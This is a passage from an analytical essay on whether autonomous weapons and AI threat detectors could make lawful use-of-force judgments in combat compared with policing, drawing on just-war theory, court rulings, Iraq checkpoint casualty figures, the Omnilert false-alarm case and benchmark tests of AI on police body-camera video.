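The most important of these principles concerns who may be killed. McMahan's 2004 article illustrates it with a villain who has kidnapped a woman and put a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down and kill you. He can no longer call off the attack. You can save yourself by shooting her or by escaping in the villain's electric car, which would kill him because the car's only battery is powering his respirator. McMahan thinks that if you must kill one of them, it should be the villain. Although he no longer threatens anyone, he is the reason that someone must die, and the woman is not responsible for the threat she poses.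 So a person becomes liable to defensive force by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not he carries it out himself.

In war, this means soldiers fighting for an unjust cause generally have no moral right to kill those who resist them. They cannot claim self-defence, because they could stop attacking and surrender. Those resisting may kill them, though McMahan would require more restraint towards soldiers known to be largely innocent. The law reflects little of this and gives both sides the same permission to kill.

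McMahan (2012) describes that permission as part of a tacit bargain. States agree not to prosecute combatants for ordinary acts of war and to treat them humanely if captured. In return, combatants must identify themselves, carry their weapons openly and not attack civilians. The bargain is meant to keep the violence of war away from ordinary life. On this view, an enemy soldier's status is a useful legal invention, and the right to kill him because of that status is a concession to the circumstances of war.

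Some theorists think this underrates the rules of war. *Limiting the Killing in War* argues that two permanent features of war make it impossible to assess each person's conduct morally, so rules that depend on individual moral status cannot regulate war. The article proposes rules based on military necessity and claims they would be morally preferable to McMahan's approach. The practical point is hard to dispute, because a platoon under fire cannot find out which of the enemy are frightened conscripts and which are enthusiasts. That is a reason for soldiers to follow simpler rules, but it does not show that the conscripts have lost their claim to live.

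If McMahan is right, a machine that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly could, as human soldiers do, obey the law of war and still wrong many of the people it killed, such as those defending their country against an invasion. The machine's task would be easier in war than in policing only because the law of war doesn't require it to answer the hardest moral question.

The concession should also shrink when circumstances improve. McMahan applied this reasoning to bin Laden, who was unarmed when the commandos shot him. They had just shot a woman in the leg to stop her charging at them, and it turned out that they could probably have captured him at little or no extra risk. McMahan concluded that killing him seemed wrong. He allowed that the government might have had a justification, since it may have been unwilling to risk even one more American life or feared that his followers would take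 hostages to win his release. If a machine made capture safer, the concern about American lives would weaken, and the moral case for trying to capture an enemy would strengthen in war as well as in policing.

However, McMahan does not think the law should permit everything that morality permits. Legal permissions need to be judged by their likely effects, and unscrupulous governments would use a right to kill terrorists as an excuse to kill their opponents. He warned in 2012 that such governments might acquire small remotely controlled drones for that purpose. The same reasoning could justify a ban on armed police machines even if a careful police force would occasionally use one well.

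### The dignity argument

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns distinguished whether machines can target people properly from whether they should target people at all. He argued that using fully autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life and dignity even if they clearly surpassed humans at targeting and could save many lives.

Human Rights Watch argues that a killing by an autonomous machine demeans the victim, in both war and policing, however accurate the machine is. On this view, every human being has inherent worth, and anyone who kills must take that worth into account. This requires understanding what a life is and what it means to lose one. A machine cannot suffer or die, feels no compassion that might make it hesitate, and handles its target as a set of data points.

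The argument is easiest to accept for killing. Heyns extended it to bodily integrity, which matters because most police force is not lethal. But the argument weakens as the harm gets smaller. Hardly anyone feels demeaned by an automatic barrier at a railway crossing, even though it restrains people without understanding them. An electroshock device that chose its own targets would be more serious.

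One reply is that human beings often fail the same test. Heyns called human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". In a lecture summarised in the Global Campus of Human Rights' *Assessing the Intersection Between Technology and Human Rights*, he acknowledged that people make targeting decisions out of hatred, revenge and exaggerated masculinity, and that a computer could filter out some of these motives. The soldiers in Gibraltar, trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, cannot have thought for long about the value of each life. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police officers violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but answers that people can also respect them, whereas machines cannot. This difference is real, but it does little for someone shot by a panicking officer who could have appreciated his worth and didn't.

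He might also care more about surviving than about who decides. In his lecture, Heyns guessed, for the sake of argument, that people might make mistakes 40 per cent of the time and computers 10 per cent. At those rates, insisting on human decisions would mean 30 more mistakes in every 100 targeting decisions. Most people who did not know whether they would be among the victims would probably choose the computer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended some autonomous weapons on similar grounds. Heyns would still reject the computer, partly because there might be nobody to hold responsible for its 10 mistakes.

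Those who share Heyns's view can avoid some of this conflict. He accepted that machines may help people make decisions, provided that humans keep meaningful control, so a police force could use a computer to catch an officer's errors and still leave the decision to the officer. But if officers were usually wrong when they overruled the computer, the force would again have to choose between protecting dignity and saving lives. It is hard to believe that dignity should take priority however many people die.

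The argument also doesn't easily explain why police should be held to stricter rules than soldiers. If a machine is unfit to kill a suspect because it can't grasp what a life is, it is equally unfit to kill a soldier. Heyns developed the argument at length for armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch finds the same principle in the law of war. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, likewise argues that humans should keep making decisions that involve complex values in both policing and war, even though machines may one day be able to satisfy the legal rules.

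A narrower version of the argument does distinguish policing from combat. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts a duty under human rights law to "individuate" the use of force with the scope for "categorical killing" under the law of war. A bomber crew that destroys a barracks at night understands what a life is but knows only that the men inside are soldiers, which is enough in war. A police machine that shot people because they matched a category would deny them the individual attention that the law requires for suspects but has never required for enemy soldiers.

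## Is combat really the simpler case?

Destroying an isolated barracks at night is one of the simpler decisions in war. If the barracks is next to a hospital, the commander has to decide how many patients' lives its destruction is worth, and few police officers face a harder question. Many soldiers also spend much of a war doing something close to police work, and in some countries the law restrains police less than an army's orders restrain its troops. These points count against the thesis that policing requires more normative judgment than combat.

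### Civilian lives and military advantage

A commander has to compare civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Suppose he wants to destroy a bridge to delay an armoured column by a day, and twelve people live in the house beside the bridge. He could estimate how many of his own soldiers the delay would save, but he would still have to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for each soldier saved. Some advantages, such as surprise or a better position for next week's attack, can hardly be converted into lives at all.

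Experienced people disagree about such cases. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal in The Hague. It thought a human rights lawyer and a combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injuries. It added that even commanders would not always agree in close cases if their training and experience differed.

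The critics are right that weighing can be harder in war. A police marksman at a siege usually has an easier comparison to make than a commander does, between the hostage-taker's life and the hostage's. Police do sometimes have to compare unlike things. Officers clearing a blocked road, for example, weigh bruises and broken bones against other people's freedom to use it. But they may not kill anyone to clear traffic, so they don't face the hardest of these comparisons. A commander has no such limit, because a large enough military advantage can justify civilian deaths.

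Human Rights Watch concludes that autonomous weapons would face "similar challenges" under the rules of war and the rules of policing. It argues that in police work the machines could not read subtle cues in people's behaviour, weigh proportionality as a human does, or talk to someone to defuse a situation. The first two limits would also hamper a machine in war, but being unable to talk would matter much less there, because a soldier has no general duty to talk to a lawful target before attacking.

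A commander can also avoid the comparison altogether when no civilians are at risk. If an enemy tank is crossing an empty desert, the expected civilian harm *C(a)* is zero, so it cannot be excessive however small the advantage *M(a)*. The remaining problems are mainly problems of recognition. The attacker still has to verify that the tank belongs to the enemy and that its crew are not surrendering. Either can be difficult, and a machine that overlooked a white cloth waved from the hatch would kill people it had no right to kill.

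In the police rule, *H(o)* includes harm to the suspect, so an officer who meets a violent man in the same desert, with nobody else for miles, must still weigh the man's injuries against whatever he threatens to do.

Policing has easy cases too, but in most of them, such as deciding whether to shoot a shoplifter, the right answer is to use no force. Cases where force is obviously right, such as a gunman firing into a crowd, are rare and can end in a second if he drops the gun. An army can also choose to send a machine only where the decisions are easy, whereas police have to go where people call them.

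Human Rights Watch notes that armies have for years used weapons with some autonomy, within limits on their targets, area and operating time. Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx, for example, shoot down incoming missiles. Police could use a similar device to bring down a hostile drone over an empty field, so these cases are easy partly because the target is an object. The tank is a better test of the thesis because it has people inside, whom the attacker may kill knowing only which army they belong to.

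### Kill or capture

The tank is an easy case only if harm to its crew does not count. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities would sometimes make such harm count. Its ninth recommendation limits force against a lawful target to "what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose".

The ICRC derived this limit from two old principles. Military necessity permits only the force required to defeat the enemy with the least expenditure of life and resources, and the principle of humanity forbids suffering that serves no military purpose. The ICRC argued that together they limit soldiers to what the situation requires, even when the treaties do not prohibit more.

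One of the ICRC's examples is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is using a mobile phone to pass targets to an attacking air force. He is taking a direct part in hostilities, so he may be attacked. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra risk to themselves or anyone nearby. Another example is an insurgent commander who leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government territory. The ICRC accepted that the principle would rarely make a difference in large battles, but expected it to matter where forces go after selected individuals in conditions resembling peacetime policing.

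Military lawyers attacked the recommendation. Schmitt (2010), in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, argued that states had already balanced necessity and humanity when they wrote the rules of war, so the two principles cannot be applied again as an extra restriction. The rules already protect an enemy who clearly wants to surrender. He called a duty to capture one who has not surrendered "purely an invention", a human rights rule presented as part of the law of war. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, withdrew from the ICRC's project along with many other experts. According to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*, he used his knowledge of wounds and ballistics to argue that supposedly lethal rifle rounds often fail to stop a person, so a soldier who hesitated over how much force to use could be killed.

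The critics seem to have the stronger case on current law, since Schmitt found no state practice behind the ICRC's reading. They are less convincing if they mean that soldiers can ignore the question. Schmitt himself accepts that capturing an enemy often makes military sense, and that rules of engagement are typically restrictive in campaigns against insurgents. At the ICRC's expert meeting, most of those who thought an army could lawfully kill a fighter asleep at home also thought a reasonable commander would probably order a capture. Gaggioli reports that they gave practical reasons: a prisoner may have useful information, and armies need the population's support.

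One expert at that meeting insisted that targeting rules must be clear and simple because combatants have to decide in a split second. This supports part of the thesis. If soldiers need simple rules, the law of war leaves out some moral questions on purpose, but commanders may reintroduce them in their orders. A machine following only the law of war would not have to consider capture, but many real orders would require it to. The ICRC describes the judgment involved as a "complex assessment" of operational and contextual circumstances.

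Israel's Supreme Court made a similar judgment a legal requirement after two human rights organisations challenged the government's policy of killing people it accused of planning or committing terrorist attacks. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch (2006) started from the position that Israel was in an armed conflict with terrorist organisations. They treated the members of those organisations as civilians, who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to HaMoked's *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel et al. v. The Government* (2006), the judges refused to declare the policy lawful or unlawful as a whole and required each killing to be examined on its merits.

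The Court set four conditions. The army must have strong and convincing information about who the person is and what he has been doing. It may not attack him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest. Expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage. An independent investigation must follow the attack. The judges allowed exceptions to the condition about arrest because an arrest might expose soldiers to too much danger or harm more bystanders than an attack would. They thought arrest might be particularly practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

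Gaggioli calls this a "mixed model" because the judges took the permission to attack from the law of war and the preference for arrest from rules much closer to police law. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that a soldier only has to recognise an enemy. It is less clear how much the ruling changed. In 2010, the UN Human Rights Committee complained that Israel had targeted and killed 184 people in Gaza since 2003, and that 155 others had died in the attacks. That count begins three years before the judgment, so it cannot show whether the army behaved differently afterwards.

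Soldiers sometimes have to apply the rules on hostilities and the rules on policing at once, which is harder than ordinary combat or ordinary policing. In the ICRC's riot case, a crowd throws stones at soldiers while fighters in the crowd fire rifles at them. Nearly all the experts agreed that the rules on hostilities govern force against the fighters and police rules govern force against the rioters. Some asked how a soldier could follow both if he could not tell the two groups apart.

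### Checkpoints in Iraq

American soldiers in Iraq faced a version of this problem every day. A car would approach a checkpoint or convoy without slowing down, and it might be carrying a bomb or a family. The soldiers were supposed to signal to the driver, then fire warning shots, then shoot at the vehicle, and shoot the driver only as a last resort. This procedure, which the US military called "escalation of force", closely resembles what police standards require.

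According to Macdonald (2006), US forces killed about 350 Iraqi civilians in such incidents in 2005. An unnamed intelligence source told him that there were about 4,000 incidents that year and that fewer than 2 per cent involved a real threat. The military did not confirm this. If these figures are roughly right, there were fewer than 80 real threats, and soldiers killed more than four civilians for each one.

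Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) describes how Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who became the second-ranking US commander in Iraq that January, tried to reduce the deaths. His staff tested lasers that could catch a driver's attention from a distance without firing a shot. They made videos to teach soldiers that an erratic driver might be a mother distracted by a car full of children. He also wanted gunners to count the people in each car, since few if any suicide car bombers had carried passengers. In April he ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty.

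By June the military was reporting one death a week. The Carnegie Council's *The Real Surge of 2007* cites the decline as proof that such deaths were not inevitable. Humanitarian groups were less sure because Chiarelli had not released a breakdown of where and how people had died, according to *Rights Groups Urge US to Release Statistics on Iraqi Casualties* (2006).

Later figures partly support the doubters. The military told McClatchy Newspapers that its soldiers had killed or wounded 429 civilians at checkpoints or near convoys in the year to mid-2007, according to Democracy Now!'s *429 Iraqis Killed, Wounded at U.S. Checkpoints in Past Year* (2007). Military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010 put the number at 567, as Islamweb's *Iraq files reveal checkpoint deaths* reports. These totals combine deaths and injuries, so they can be compared with the military's count for early 2006,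 which was more than 30 deaths and 60 injuries in eight weeks, but not directly with the claim of one death a week.

| Period | Killed per week | Killed or wounded per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 7 | not known |
| Eight weeks in early 2006 | about 4 | about 12 |
| June 2006 | 1 | not known |
| Year to mid-2007, military's figure | not known | about 8 |
| Year to mid-2007, leaked logs | not known | about 11 |

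Casualties fell by about a third after early 2006 according to the military's figures, but hardly at all according to the leaked figures. The number of American troops rose in 2007, which may have led to more encounters, and deaths may have fallen even if injuries did not. The safest conclusion is that the new procedures probably saved lives in the first half of 2006, but nobody has shown how long the improvement lasted.

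Most of the soldiers' mistakes were about facts, such as taking a confused driver for a bomber. A machine that judged speed and distance more accurately might have made fewer of them. But better recognition would not settle how sure a gunner must be before he fires, or how much danger he should accept to spare a driver who is probably harmless. A week before Chiarelli spoke to Stars and Stripes, a gunner near Fallujah had fired at a car that turned out to be full of explosives. Waiting longer before firing would have spared many drivers but might have killed that gunner and the people around him. The army left this decision to some of its most junior soldiers.

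### A remotely controlled gun in Hebron

Soldiers have also been among the first to use machines for work that resembles policing. In September 2022, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the army had installed a remote-controlled gun at a checkpoint in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where soldiers and Palestinian residents often clash. The system, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and its software helps it follow a target. The army said it was testing the gun for dispersing crowds and would not use live ammunition.

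A soldier decides when to fire, so this weapon is remotely operated, not autonomous. In November 2022, the Associated Press reported that the army had put similar guns on a tower above Al-Aroub, a refugee camp near Hebron, and that witnesses had seen them fire at protesters. The army has released little information about the results of the Hebron trial.

The gun belongs to an army, but its task is crowd control, so police standards apply. The soldier at the controls must therefore judge whether a person in the street is dangerous enough to justify a sponge-tipped bullet, and whether it would be better to wait. Automatic aiming may help the soldier hit the right person, but it does not help with either judgment.

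### Police under looser rules

Boddens Hosang notes in *The Effects of Paradigm Shifts* that modern operations usually require far more restraint from soldiers than the law of war does, and that some are planned around an estimate of no civilian harm. Governments impose these limits to keep public support and do not regard them as legal duties.

Police in the United States work under constitutional rules that are looser than the UN standards, but the Supreme Court set an important limit in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis officer had chased Edward Garner, a 15-year-old suspected of burglary, to a fence behind a house. The officer was reasonably sure that the boy was unarmed, but shot him in the back of the head as he began to climb over. Garner had taken a purse and ten dollars. Tennessee law allowed police to use all necessary means to arrest a fleeing suspect, whatever the crime.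 The Court held that officers may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or to others.

Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor*, the Court set the general test for police use of force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried into a shop for orange juice to stop an insulin reaction, then hurried out when he saw a long queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his explanations and broke his foot. The Court held that judges must ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the point of view of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. They should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to flee.

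The *Graham* test does not require officers to use the least force that would work. An American soldier at a Baghdad checkpoint was supposed to try a series of milder measures before shooting a driver, but the Constitution sets no such sequence for police at an American roadside. Many police departments have stricter policies, but violating them does not necessarily violate the Constitution.

In *When Is Police Violence Justified?* (2008), the law professor Rachel Harmon argued that the "reasonableness" test gives officers and courts little guidance, because the Supreme Court has explained neither what makes force reasonable nor how the test's factors fit together. A judge can find that the crime was minor, the threat uncertain and the resistance strong, and still not know which side should win. Harmon proposed borrowing the structure of self-defence law, under which force must respond to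 an imminent threat and be necessary and proportionate. That would bring American law closer to the international standards.

For years, some federal courts simplified the test by looking only at the moment when the officer felt threatened. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls on a rental car. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and, about two seconds later, fired the first of two shots, killing him. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds when the officer was clinging to the moving car. The Supreme Court held that judges must look at all the circumstances, including earlier events in the encounter. It did not decide whether officers should be held responsible for danger they created themselves, such as by jumping onto a car.

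Some states have gone further. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary, either to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury or to stop certain dangerous people from escaping. The law, passed in 2019, defines an imminent harm as one that must be "instantly confronted and addressed", so fear of what someone might do later is not enough. Courts must also consider how the officer behaved before the shooting. Legislators removed a stricter definition of "necessary" from the bill during negotiations with police groups, which left judges to work out much of the word's meaning. In 2021, Maryland adopted a broader rule that requires any use of force by police to be necessary and proportionate.

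These differences show that police do not always work under stricter rules than soldiers, but a looser rule is not necessarily simpler to apply. The permission to attack enemy soldiers is both loose and fairly simple, because it depends mainly on recognising them. "Reasonable" force is also a loose standard, but applying it takes a great deal of judgment, and Harmon complains that the law gives officers too little help with it. After *Barnes*, anyone applying the standard also has to consider more of the encounter. A police machine in the United States might be allowed to use more force than the UN standards permit, yet the decision to use force might be no easier to make.

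### A narrower thesis

Policing does not always require richer normative judgment than combat. A commander who attacks a target in a crowded city may face a harder question than most police officers ever do, and a soldier at a checkpoint faces much the same question as an officer at a roadblock.

Combat is simpler than policing in at least some cases. The law of war permits some attacks on people in which the attacker can recognise the targets by their status and no civilian is in danger. Commanders can settle the questions of value before such an attack, leaving a machine mainly with questions of fact. International police standards permit no force of this kind. Police must always weigh the suspect's injuries, and whether those injuries are justified depends on what he does during the encounter, so nobody can decide this beforehand.

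The claim that combat is simpler holds for open battle even if the ICRC is right about capture, since the ICRC expects its principle to make little difference there. It does not support using autonomous weapons in towns, where soldiers often have to make the same judgments as police. A machine's success against tanks in a desert would be poor evidence that it could be trusted at a checkpoint, whoever was in charge of it.

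## Can a machine tell who is dangerous among civilians?

A machine at a checkpoint or on a city street can't rely on enemy uniforms to tell who is dangerous, so it has to notice what people are holding, doing and saying, and judge what they are likely to do next. Software has become fairly good at noticing some of these cues, but there is much less evidence that it can judge what someone is likely to do. Because very few passers-by are dangerous, most of the alarms raised by even an excellent detector would be false.

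### Seeing and inferring

A camera can record an object, such as a knife, an act, such as running away, and sometimes a person's condition, such as bleeding or unsteadiness. These observations don't settle whether police may use force on him. That depends on what he intends, how soon he could do it, and whether something milder would stop him, all of which police have to infer. The last of these is especially hard to learn from experience. An officer who shoots a man never finds out whether another minute of talking would have worked, so the records a machine might train on don't contain the answer.

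A weapon is weak evidence of a threat where people may lawfully carry one. More than half of US states let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit. In Britain, where the law is much stricter, a chef may still carry knives to work. In 2016, a Minnesota police officer pulled over Philando Castile, who told him that he had a gun, for which he held a permit. Seconds later the officer shot him dead. The officer later said he thought Castile was reaching for the gun, but Castile's girlfriend, who was in the car, said he was reaching for his driving licence. Correctly detecting the gun would not have helped a machine decide whether to shoot.

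Police can also mistake illness, deafness or confusion for defiance. In 2017, Oklahoma City police killed Magdiel Sanchez, who did not drop the metal pipe he was holding when they ordered him to. He was deaf, and his neighbours were shouting that he couldn't hear. In 2015, an officer in Alabama threw Sureshbhai Patel, an Indian grandfather who spoke almost no English, to the ground and left him partly paralysed. Dethorne Graham's insulin reaction looked like drunkenness to the officers who handcuffed him. In Arizona in 2016, Daniel Shaver, who was unarmed, was sobbing and crawling along a hotel corridor while police shouted confusing orders at him. An officer shot him because his hand had moved towards his waist.

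The officers in these cases mostly saw what was happening but misinterpreted it. A machine that spoke Patel's language might have avoided hurting him, but only if it first accounted for the possibility that he disobeyed because he hadn't understood.

### Rare threats

Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of the people who are real threats and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It scans 100,000 people passing through a railway station, one of whom is about to attack someone. It will almost certainly flag the attacker, but it will also flag about 100 other people.

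Suppose the same detector scans 1,000 people on a battlefield, half of whom are enemy fighters. It flags 495 of the 500 fighters and, on average, 0.5 civilians.

| | Station | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases among them | 1 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | about 1 | 495 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 0.5 |
| Share of alarms that are false | about 99% | about 0.1% |

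The detector is equally accurate in both places. The difference comes from Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability. Let *p* be the share of people who are real cases, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

At the station, the proportion of attackers, *p*, is so small that false alarms vastly outnumber true ones. Catching more attackers would hardly help, because the share the detector catches, *s*, is already close to 1. The designers would have to lower *f*, the rate at which it wrongly flags innocent people. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. For 99 per cent to be real, it could wrongly flag only one in ten million.

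The same arithmetic applies to human judgment, which may help explain why so few of the drivers who alarmed American soldiers at Iraqi checkpoints seem to have been real threats.

The comparison overstates how well the detector would work in combat, however, because fighters rarely make up half of the people in view when civilians are present. In a town where 10 fighters are hiding among 10,000 residents, about half the detector's alarms would be false, and an army that attacked everyone the detector flagged would kill about as many civilians as fighters. Police, on the other hand, often have information about whom to check. If one in five callers who report an armed attacker is right, and police point the detector only at the people the callers describe, more than 99 per cent of its alarms will be correct. False alarms are therefore a stronger objection to machines that watch crowds for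 someone to stop than to machines that police send to a particular person.

It also assumes that the machine detects threats, but the products on sale detect guns. If 3,000 people in the station were lawfully carrying guns, a perfect gun detector would raise about 3,000 alarms for one attacker.

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, having it examine everyone the first one flagged would cut the expected number of false alarms from 100 to 0.1, and about nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. But the mistakes often coincide, because something that looks like a pistol to one program may well look like one to another program or to a person. Some American schools use human reviewers as their second check.

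### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was holding a packet of crisps while he waited with friends for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert, a program that scans the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him, and armed police came. In an interview quoted by Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Allen said one of the first things he wondered was "was I about to die?"

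Allen and three friends sued the company, the county and several officials in November 2026. According to their complaint, officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (recounted in Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). One officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

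Several people had looked at the images by then. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and by 7.06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first patrol officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

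The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Anyone who enlarged the image on a phone, as the principal had, could miss the message cancelling the alert. The investigators also found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of the boy's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, and not just to the packet. A police officer might have noticed the same things.

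Omnilert said that the process had "functioned as intended", since the software is meant to pass doubtful images to people. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but not of the whole process. The reviewers with authority to cancel the alert made the right decision within two minutes, but this didn't protect Allen because the alert had also gone to people who were supposed to receive it only for information, and any of them could act on it. When the patrol officers heard about the alert, they were no longer told that it was uncertain, much as had happened in the briefings before the Gibraltar shootings. The plaintiffs want a court to bar the county from using the system until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

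The system's record fits the base-rate calculation. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's findings that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 4 in every 10,000 flagged objects needed police attention. The rest were not all mistakes, because some were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

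Other AI weapons detectors have made similar errors. In December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a detector flagged camera footage of a boy holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle" (News 6, *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025). The vendor's analysts were supposed to confirm each alert before anyone called the police, but that check apparently failed (TechSpot, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026).

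Designers could reduce false alarms by raising the software's threshold for an alert, but it would then miss more guns. Omnilert faces a lawsuit alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025.

### What models see in police video

Detecting a gun in a single image is much simpler than following an encounter between police and a member of the public. Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested AI on a task of each kind in *From Weapons to Events*. They first built a system that matches a photograph of a seized knife against a catalogue of 543 types, and British police now use it. It scored 85.7 out of 100 for ranking the correct matches near the top on moderately difficult photographs, but only 63.4 on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations.

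Mustafa and Husain then tested whether AI could describe what happens in footage from body-worn cameras. They gathered 27 publicly released recordings from 16 British police forces, 118 minutes in all, and compared four "pipelines", chains of programs that turn a recording into a list of events and a transcript. Two annotators marked when each of 16 types of event occurred, such as Taser use, a foot chase or an arrest, by correcting a draft that other AI models had produced.

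| Pipeline | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Misattributed utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

Event F1 measures how well the pipeline's list of events matches the annotators' list. Two events match if they are of the same type and the time they share is at least 30 per cent of the time they cover together. Let *P* be the percentage of the pipeline's events that match one of the annotators', and *R* the percentage of the annotators' events that the pipeline found. Then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and a perfect list scores 100. If *P* and *R* were equal, a score of 63.1 would mean that the pipeline missed or misplaced more than a third of the annotators' events, and that more than a third of the events it reported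 matched none of theirs.

An event is unsupported if a reviewer cannot confirm it from the recording. It may have happened out of shot, so it isn't necessarily false. Another AI model judged which events were unsupported, and it also counted duplicates and partly supported events.

The best pipeline got only 5.7 per cent of the words wrong, but it attributed more than a quarter of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example to a member of the public when an officer was speaking. If a bystander shouts a threat and the machine attributes it to the suspect, the suspect will seem far more dangerous than he is.

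These numbers are rough. Another 27 recordings might have produced quite different scores, and Mustafa and Husain ran each pipeline only once and give no margins of error for the scores. News outlets had published 24 of the recordings, so the sample contains too many dramatic incidents and too few ordinary conversations. The models may also have seen some of the footage in training. In a check against human labels, the judging model wrongly accepted only one of 25 unsupported events, but with so few cases its true error rate could be as high as one in five. Newer models are already available and would probably do better.

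Poor footage is part of what makes it hard for a machine to tell who is dangerous. *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) divided 15 videos from police in Rochester, New York, into ten-second pieces and labelled 428 of them. In 19 per cent, the picture was too dark, blurred or obstructed for people to tell whether the officer was indoors, outdoors or in a car. A third of these unclear pieces showed intense, irregular movement, compared with 8 per cent of the outdoor ones, which suggests that body-worn camera footage is often worst during a struggle. A drone or a fixed camera might have a steadier view.

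The best model in that study classified movement correctly 88 per cent of the time. But 81 per cent of the labelled pieces showed routine movement, so a model that classified every piece as routine would have done nearly as well on a similar mix.

Mustafa and Husain designed their test for reviewing recordings, not for deciding whether to use force. The pipelines examined one frame per second, and a hand can reach a waistband between frames. The researchers also instructed the general-purpose models not to infer anyone's intent or mental state, and the annotators labelled what people did but not why.

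In two of the recordings, officers restrained a person who turned out to be the victim. The annotators labelled this as restraint until the footage revealed the mistake. A model with a perfect score would have correctly reported that an officer was holding a member of the public, but this would not have helped the officer realise he had the wrong person.

### Reading people

Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever interpret contextual information about people as well as humans do. It argues that a machine without emotions could not predict the emotions of others, whereas police officers can read a suspect's intentions by relating to him as a fellow human being. It also warns that people may become anxious in front of a machine, which could then mistake their fear for a threat.

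The argument about emotions is weak. A dog handler can learn to tell when a dog is about to bite without feeling what the dog feels, and a machine could learn similarly from recordings. It is also risky to say "ever" when models are improving so quickly. But the tests on police video don't refute Human Rights Watch, because they didn't measure how well models read intentions.

Some errors appear fixable. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a project partly staffed by employees of the Taser manufacturer Axon, found that current models often overlook important details in chaotic police footage. In one example, a model's first summary of a chase mentioned only one officer because nothing had directed the model to look for others. When the system asked whether other officers were present, the model found evidence of them.

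Even if a machine could correctly estimate a 30 per cent chance that a man with a knife will lunge at someone, a person would still have to decide whether that risk justifies giving him an electric shock.

Human Rights Watch compares machines with officers who read people well, but many officers don't. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll and colleagues (2002) studied one source of error with a simple video game. They showed participants, mostly students, pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet, and told them to "shoot" only the armed men. When participants had to hurry, they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

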